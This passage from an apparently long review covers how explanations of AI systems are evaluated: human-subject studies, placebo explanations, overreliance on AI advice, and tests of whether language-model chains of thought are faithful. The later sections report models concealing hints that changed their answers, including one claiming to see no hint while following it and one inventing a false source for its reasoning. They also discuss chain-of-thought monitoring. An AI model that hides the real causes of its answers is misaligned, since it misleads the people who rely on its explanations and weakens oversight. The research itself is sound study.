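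The researchers suspect that attention explains the reversal. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but people can judge a plate of food while ignoring it. A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task.

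*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people can be good at predicting a model's output and bad at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Its price predictions were practically the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

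In the first experiment (1,250 people), participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw none.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. The coefficients showed the reason for the mistake, yet people who could see them corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment (750 people) with prices scaled down to typical US levels gave the same result.

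In the third experiment (1,000 people), participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the odd apartment, or guessing the model's high price first might have pulled their own estimates upwards. The fourth experiment (800 people) dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the coefficients again corrected less, so guessing can't be the whole cause. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. This supports the distraction account, in which the harm came from how the screen directed people's attention, something a designer can change.

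### Why studies need a placebo explanation

Many studies compare people who receive explanations with people who receive none. Besides getting the information in the explanation, the first group has more to read and may take the extra text as a sign of care or competence. When Buçinca and colleagues added explanations to the AI's recommendations, average trust rose from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale and felt understanding from 3.67 to 3.84. They had no group that would show whether the content of the explanations caused these increases.

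A placebo explanation provides that comparison. It looks like an explanation but gives no information about the reasons for the output. Applicant 2 might read, "The model refused your application because it did not meet the conditions for approval." If applicants like this letter as much as one that mentions income and savings, their satisfaction is not evidence that the second letter informed them. To test whether it did, the lender would need to ask applicants a question that only an informed reader could answer, such as whether large savings would have changed the decision.

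*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations in a food recommendation app raised users' trust and sense of understanding about as much as real ones did. Shymanski and colleagues expected to confirm that almost any explanation increases satisfaction, whatever its quality, and tested this with chess puzzles.

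Participants practised on up to ten chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended a move after they made a mistake, then solved up to five without help. One group got only the recommendations. A placebo group also got uninformative sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third group got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). The score for each puzzle depended on how many moves and seconds a participant needed to solve it. For example, two moves and 50 seconds gave a score of 0.1.

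| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average score without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

The expected effect on satisfaction did not appear among the 96 people who answered the survey. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, or in how well they thought the assistant explained its moves. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

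The scores show why a placebo group is useful. After the help stopped, people given useful explanations scored significantly better than those given placebos, but not significantly better than those given no explanation. During practice, the placebo group did better than the group without explanations, so a study that ended there might have concluded that the assistant had taught people something. The scores without help come from only 70 people, because Shymanski and colleagues excluded unfinished puzzles, very slow attempts and attempts with more than ten mistakes. Removing the worst attempts may have distorted the comparison if one group made more of them. The puzzles also tested how well people had learned chess tactics, which is related to understanding the assistant but not the same.

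### How often researchers test, and how well

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus. Only 253 of them had terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract. Three people judged each of the 253 and found that 16 were off topic and that 128, or 0.7% of all 18,254 papers, included a test of the method with people. In some of the others, researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

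Moshkovitz and colleagues reported a figure of 11% for machine learning conferences, about 16 times Suh and colleagues' 0.7%, mainly because the two groups searched differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read each paper, while Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" next to one such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". Their list did not include "study", so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", and the 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Their 18,254 papers also came from every field, and probably include many that apply an existing method to a new problem.

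Another count confirms that 128 is too low. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. If all 607 were among Suh and colleagues' papers, they would make up 3.3% of the total. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated a method with users. The estimates differ widely, but under all of them, most papers offer no evidence from people.

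Many of the existing studies are also weak. Pičulin and colleagues found that most were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and had no baseline or placebo explanations for comparison. Most also used participants and situations that bore little resemblance to those the explanations were meant for. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or on students in place of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one that contained errors of grammar or logic. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) adds that many studies don't report the participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, so readers can't tell whom the results apply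 to.

### Language models as stand-in participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the simulation test to a language model instead. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did this to evaluate systems in which a language model runs tools such as SHAP and writes up the results as an explanation. They trained three AI players for the survival game Crafter: one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. Across 41 situations, each system then answered questions about the players, such as why one made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

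Kim and colleagues score each explanation with the same language model that wrote it. The model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game and the action the player should then take if the claim is right. For example, if the explanation is that the player made a pickaxe to get iron, the model could propose removing the iron and predict what the player would do instead. Kim and colleagues then make the change, run the player and check the prediction. The score is the share of predictions that come true. The model can't reward a persuasive style, because the player's behaviour determines whether each prediction is correct.

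Kim and colleagues' own system tests the claims in a draft by changing the game, then writes the final answer. It scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing approach. All the systems that wrote prose scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so fluency was almost no help in judging whether an explanation was right. The score probably favours their system, because both use the same kind of check. The predictions also differ from one explanation to the next, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a broad strategy.

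The score measures whether the conclusions a language model draws from an explanation are true of the player. It depends partly on what the language model already knows. Random guessing would score 0.5 on three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model that wrote explanations without using any tools scored 0.74, more than every system that examined the model being explained. It could guess that earlier crimes would raise a predicted risk of reoffending. When Kim and colleagues removed the number of earlier crimes from the data and retrained the model being explained, the score on the reoffending dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs to prevent people from guessing in a similar way.

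Kim and colleagues ran no study with human participants, and they write that one is needed to confirm that better scores mean better human understanding. The most direct check would be to give people and the language model the same explanations and fixed set of test cases, with placebo explanations, faulty explanations and no explanation as comparisons. If both groups ranked the explanation methods in the same order, a researcher could use the language model to choose between methods. To predict whether a bank's loan officers would understand a particular explanation, the language model would also have to make the same mistakes as the officers.

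The experiments with people show which mistakes to look for. In Baer and colleagues' study, 28 of the 51 people given perfect heatmaps got fewer than 80% of the curves right. If a language model had taken the test in their place and solved nearly all the curves, the heatmaps would have seemed far more helpful than they were. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see the model's coefficients, unless a message drew their attention to the bathrooms. A language model that always noticed the bathrooms would not have revealed that showing the coefficients caused a problem.

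## Whether explanations improve human decisions

Companies and hospitals often add explanations to an AI's advice, hoping the person making the final decision will notice when the advice is wrong. Understanding the explanation may not be enough. A loan officer could learn exactly how the lending model uses income and savings and still be unable to tell which borrowers will repay. Researchers therefore give people a series of cases with an AI's advice, add explanations for some of them, and compare people's final decisions with the right answers.

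### Why accuracy alone misleads

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Accuracy does not separate the two errors, so it can rise while overreliance gets worse.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. People who follow it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, accept 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so they get 68 cases right.

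| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Explanation that exposes half of the errors | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| AI alone | 80 | 20 | 80 |

With the convincing explanation, people follow the advice more often, in 90% of cases. Their score rises to 74, but they accept 18 of the 20 errors instead of 16 and still score lower than the AI would alone. The explanation that exposes errors also produces a score of 74, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the two explanations.

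In this example, the score starts at 80, drops by one for each right recommendation that people reject, and rises by one for each wrong one they reject. To beat the AI, they must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, although right ones are four times as common. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Some studies can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a gain in accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so agreeing with it more often could only help participants.

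Researchers also disagree about what appropriate reliance means. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found three different views of it in 22 studies. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance by outcomes. In their example, an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, and one defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. This is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, because somebody has to estimate how well the person and the AI would each do on such a case. Counting how often people accept wrong advice is still a useful way to compare two groups that see the same cases, since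 bad luck affects both equally.

### How much explanations add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most complete summary of how explanations affect accuracy. This meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured the share of correct decisions in classification tasks and gave each kind of support to a different group of people. The meta-analysis compared AI advice with explanations to no support (4,589 participants) and to AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

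The effects below are in standard deviations. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of about 0.9 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained AI advice against no support** | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained against unexplained AI advice** | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
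| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

AI advice with explanations clearly helped people compared with no support, but nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the advice. The additional effect of the explanations was small, and it was larger in studies with weaker methods, such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. Haag reports the effect in studies with some concerns about bias as statistically significant, but its interval includes zero. Only four studies had a high risk of bias, but excluding them reduces the overall effect of explanations to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. In the comparison with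 no support, by contrast, studies at low risk of bias found a larger effect than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37).

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The intervals for counterfactual and example-based explanations are wide enough to include both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm, so the result doesn't show that all types are equally good.

Results also varied between studies, especially in the comparison with no support. In the comparison with unexplained advice, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation. Removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10.

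Even a reliable gain of 0.09 would not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. If the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, explanations will raise their accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often, as in the invented example.

### Explanations as persuasion

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies usually cited in favour of explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people, even when they had its help. In one study, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its advice, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

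Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered questions from the US law school admission test. They learned the right answer after each case and earned a bonus for each case they got right. Those judging reviews could earn a further bonus if their overall accuracy was above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time. About 100 people took part in each version.

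On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's advice and its confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different from the 89%. For beer reviews and law school questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

For book reviews that the AI misjudged, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5 points. People working alone had judged most of those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became wary of the AI after seeing such obvious mistakes.

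The researchers also tried to make the explanations less persuasive. When the AI was unsure, an adaptive version highlighted words supporting both possible answers. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, possibly because they became suspicious without knowing the right answer. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by human experts didn't significantly change accuracy either.

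Language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them a language model's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The explanations were supporting details of the kind chatbots usually give, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

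| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

*The average gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.*

Explanations increased accuracy by about 3 points on average, but also led people to accept more wrong answers. Sources alone made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

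Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, which is why participants agreed with wrong answers so often. They also prompted ChatGPT to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, so the experiment measures how people respond to a language model's errors, not how often current models make them.

People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the lower reliance.

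### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Sources may have helped because they gave people something to check the answer against. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. They compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a person may need a long time to find a way out of a maze but can quickly check a path that an AI has drawn.

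Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea with mazes. They assume that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

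In the first of five experiments, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, increased accuracy. Checking a drawn path saves little work if the maze is easy to solve.

The next experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and overreliance was higher than with the drawn path. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

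In another experiment, overreliance was lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to read.

These experiments are good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable and that the effort of checking matters. But a drawn path is unusually helpful because anyone can see that it is wrong if it crosses a wall. Most attributions don't make errors so easy to see. Fok and Weld give the example of a highlighted sentence stating where Einstein was born, which settles the question if the source is reliable. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. Explanations of the same type can therefore differ in how well they help people check an answer, which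 may be one reason Haag found no clear effect of explanation type.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people and the AI did better together than either did alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and there was no such gain. In the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI did better together with or without the explanations. The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the outcomes had been published.

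On this view, faithfulness matters much less for a single decision than for debugging. An explanation that lets someone check the answer can help even if it misrepresents the model's reasoning, and a faithful explanation may not help. A loan officer can't determine from faithful attributions whether applicant 2, who has only a clean payment record, would repay. But the attributions could help the officer find a mistake in the data. If they show that the lack of a steady income led to the refusal, and the file contains recent payslips, the officer can quickly see that the model received the wrong input.

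An explanation can improve a decision only if the person looks at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested didn't follow it.

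Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. The AI also agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, which gave people little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, which fits the idea that they save effort when checking seems unnecessary. But this makes them unlikely to notice when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

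People may also differ in how they use explanations. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two experiments on loan approval and hiring, with 242 participants, to compare feature attributions with more general descriptions of the model's rules. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, attributions reduced overreliance among people who reported less enjoyment of demanding thinking, but increased it among those who reported more. This reversal rests on only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = 0.041), so it is too weak a basis for a lender to choose explanations by personality. The results were clearer when the AI was right, with high AI confidence nearly tripling the odds of a correct decision and attributions raising them by about half compared with the general descriptions.

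### Learning from outcomes

People who never find out whether an AI's advice was right have little chance to learn when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments therefore underestimate what people can achieve with an AI. They reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with this feedback.

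The results below compare people and AI together with whichever was better alone. A positive number means complementary performance.

| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

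This effect is plausible but not yet established. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The positive estimate is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

Berger and colleagues' measure also can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and people and the AI did better together than either did alone, so the versions with explanations succeeded by this measure. But people did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. To test the learning account properly, researchers would have to vary feedback and explanations independently in the same experiment.

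People can also conclude too much from a little feedback. One participant in Bansal and colleagues' study stopped taking the AI's advice after following it led to two wrong answers. Useful feedback is much scarcer in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these experiments used online volunteers, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, which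 were reasonably accurate in three cases and deliberately biased in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used.

| Model's predictions | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from 73.0% without AI.*

The heatmaps did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest improvement is possible. But even with a 7.2-point benefit, much of the harm from the biased model would remain.

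*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the trial, describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians could have noticed the bias from the model's heatmap, because it highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Regulators had called for explanations partly so that clinicians could catch such errors.

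Fok and Weld's account suggests why this is difficult. A clinician has to know what the heatmap represents and recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant. Even then, the heatmap only shows that the model's reasoning is poor. The diagnosis could still be right, and the clinician has to judge that without help.

A smaller study also found little benefit from image explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an attribution map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. All the neurosurgeons went through the three stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

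### From short experiments to months of use

These results are of limited use to a lender or hospital that plans to use explanations for months. Participants in the experiments by Bansal, Vasconcelos and Kim and their colleagues spent roughly 13 to 20 minutes on the task, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Over months, professionals might learn which kinds of advice to distrust, or they might stop reading explanations that look the same every day.

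The simulated maze AI was also wrong in 20% of cases, and a deployed model may be wrong far less often. If people weigh effort against benefit, they will have less reason to check an AI that is nearly always right. The stakes in a loan office are higher than a 50-cent bonus, which should encourage checking, but a full workload leaves less time for each check. The maze experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

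The evidence suggests that deployers shouldn't count on explanations to help people catch a model's errors. Showing the model's confidence is simpler and worked as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so deployers should expect any explanation to do better than that. Participants' ratings aren't enough to show whether it does, because people sometimes prefer the explanation that leaves more errors uncorrected.

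A lender could run its own test with old loans whose outcomes it knows. It would randomly show some officers explanations and others only the model's confidence, then count how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of wrong advice accepted would take about 80 pieces of wrong advice per group, and more if each officer judged many of them. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, each group would need at least 1,600 ordinary cases, so the lender would probably need to select extra cases where the model was wrong. Repeating the test after six months would show whether the officers had learned anything or stopped reading the explanations. The officers might be more careful than usual if they knew it was a test, and the old files would include no outcomes for applicants the lender refused.

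## Evaluating explanations of large language models

A lender could replace its scoring formula with a large language model that reads each application and writes a recommendation. Loan officers would have no formula to check an explanation against, and they might well treat the model's chain of thought as the explanation. Many researchers do something similar. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

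Researchers can explain a language model by examining the activity inside its network and describing what it computes, instead of relying on the text the model writes about itself. They test these two kinds of explanation in different ways.

### The hint test

The most common test of a chain of thought is to add a cue to the question and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. Suppose the lender's language model recommends approving applicant 1, who has a steady income, large savings and a clean payment record. The tester adds the sentence "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one" and runs the model again. If the model now recommends refusal, and its chain of thought gives only doubts about the applicant's income as the reason, the text omits a factor that changed the result.

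According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. They swayed language models with cues such as an answer attributed to an expert, and the chains of thought didn't mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint while following it, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

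Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, the newest of them from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The measure is

disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the text acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

The models switched in about a third of the runs with the five text hints (10,276 cases). The sixth hint, which reordered the options, rarely worked. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. By that standard, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

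DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge used a broader definition of disclosure.

The definition matters a great deal. Young also tried a more lenient method. It searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the texts without a match to a panel of three language models.

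| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

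Claude judged the models fairly bad at disclosing the professor's opinion, but a keyword search found that they disclosed it almost every time. The search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), finds that the two methods differ by 30.6 percentage points on the same texts for the model Qwen3.5-27B. Young did not compare either method with human judgements, so the ranking of models is more useful than any single percentage, though even the ranking depends partly on the method.

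A loan officer may never see the full chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

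### What the hint test can't detect

Failing the hint test is fairly good evidence that an explanation omits a cause of the model's answer, because the tester added that cause to the prompt. It isn't conclusive for a single answer, since language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If the model would have switched answers without the hint, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is correct.

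Passing is much weaker evidence, because the test checks only for the cause that the tester inserted. The lender's model could mention the branch manager's opinion, add three paragraphs about a payment record that had no effect on the recommendation, and still pass. The judge also sees only the text, so it judges whether the reasoning "depends" on the hint partly by how plausible that seems.

The test also ignores influence too weak to change the answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how hints shift the probability of each answer in small open models. On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose the shift is 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If the suggested answer started at 30%, it rises to 76%, and the model will probably switch to it. If it started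 at 1%, it rises to 7%, and the model will probably keep its original answer. The hint had the same influence in both cases, but the test would usually count only the first.

Guo and colleagues attributed some hints to a professor, some to a friend and some to a dog. Answers still shifted toward the hint even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source. One model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." That explanation fully discloses the hint's influence and would pass the hint test, but the reader can also see from it that the answer has no good basis. Disclosure is useful in practice because a loan officer who reads that the model deferred to the branch manager can disregard the recommendation.

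### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. No short text could list every influence on the answer, and one that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a model may leave out a hint because writing it down doesn't help the model reach an answer.

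Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the texts failed. They then replaced each failed text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% with one model and one kind of hint.

They also separated two ways a hint can affect an answer, directly and through the model's written reasoning. Suppose the lender's model has a 10% probability of refusing applicant 1 given the original application and its original reasoning. If the tester adds the manager's remark but keeps the original reasoning, the probability rises to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If the tester leaves out the remark but inserts the reasoning the model wrote when the remark was included, the probability rises to 50%, so the indirect effect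 is 40 points.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. The written reasoning therefore influenced the model's answer rather than only justifying it afterward. However, some texts state the answer, so part of the effect may come from the model copying it.

An indirect effect doesn't make the text a good explanation either. In the lending example, the doubts about income help cause the refusal, but the model wrote them only because of the manager's remark. Applicant 1 would read about the doubts but not the remark, which is the strongest reason to contest the decision.

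Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is less convincing. They sampled many answers to the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would disclose the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model at k = 16, which they take as a sign that the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one disclosure can only rise as k grows. If a model disclosed the hint in each text with an independent probability of 13%, the chance would also reach 89% after 16 attempts. They point out that the chance hardly rose for two less obvious hints, but that would also happen if the disclosure rate for those hints was close to zero. The disclosure rate for a single text matters more to someone like a loan applicant, who receives only one explanation.

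### Tasks that need written reasoning

Reasoning text should be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It collected difficult maths problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then gave the model a clue to the answer. A correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

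Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR checked which clues each model could solve without writing out any reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which the text plausibly showed neither the steps nor any mention of the clue.

This is strong evidence that the text contained the main steps, but METR's standard was lenient about where the information came from. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The text passes because it contains the calculation. A developer could learn a lot from such text about whether the model used a clue. In METR's tests, another language model that read the reasoning and the final output recognised 99.3% of the answers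 that relied on a clue, and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of the genuine solutions. But somebody who wanted to contest the answer would receive a false account of its source.

METR tested three models from 2025 and used a special prompt to make them rely on the clues. The result also covers only tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing. A language model could probably weigh applicant 1's three features without writing anything, so it wouldn't have to write down its real reasons. Working through two years of bank statements would be closer to METR's harder clues. The range of tasks that require written reasoning is probably shrinking. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which are better at predicting text can also do more without written reasoning.

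### Scoring labels for internal features

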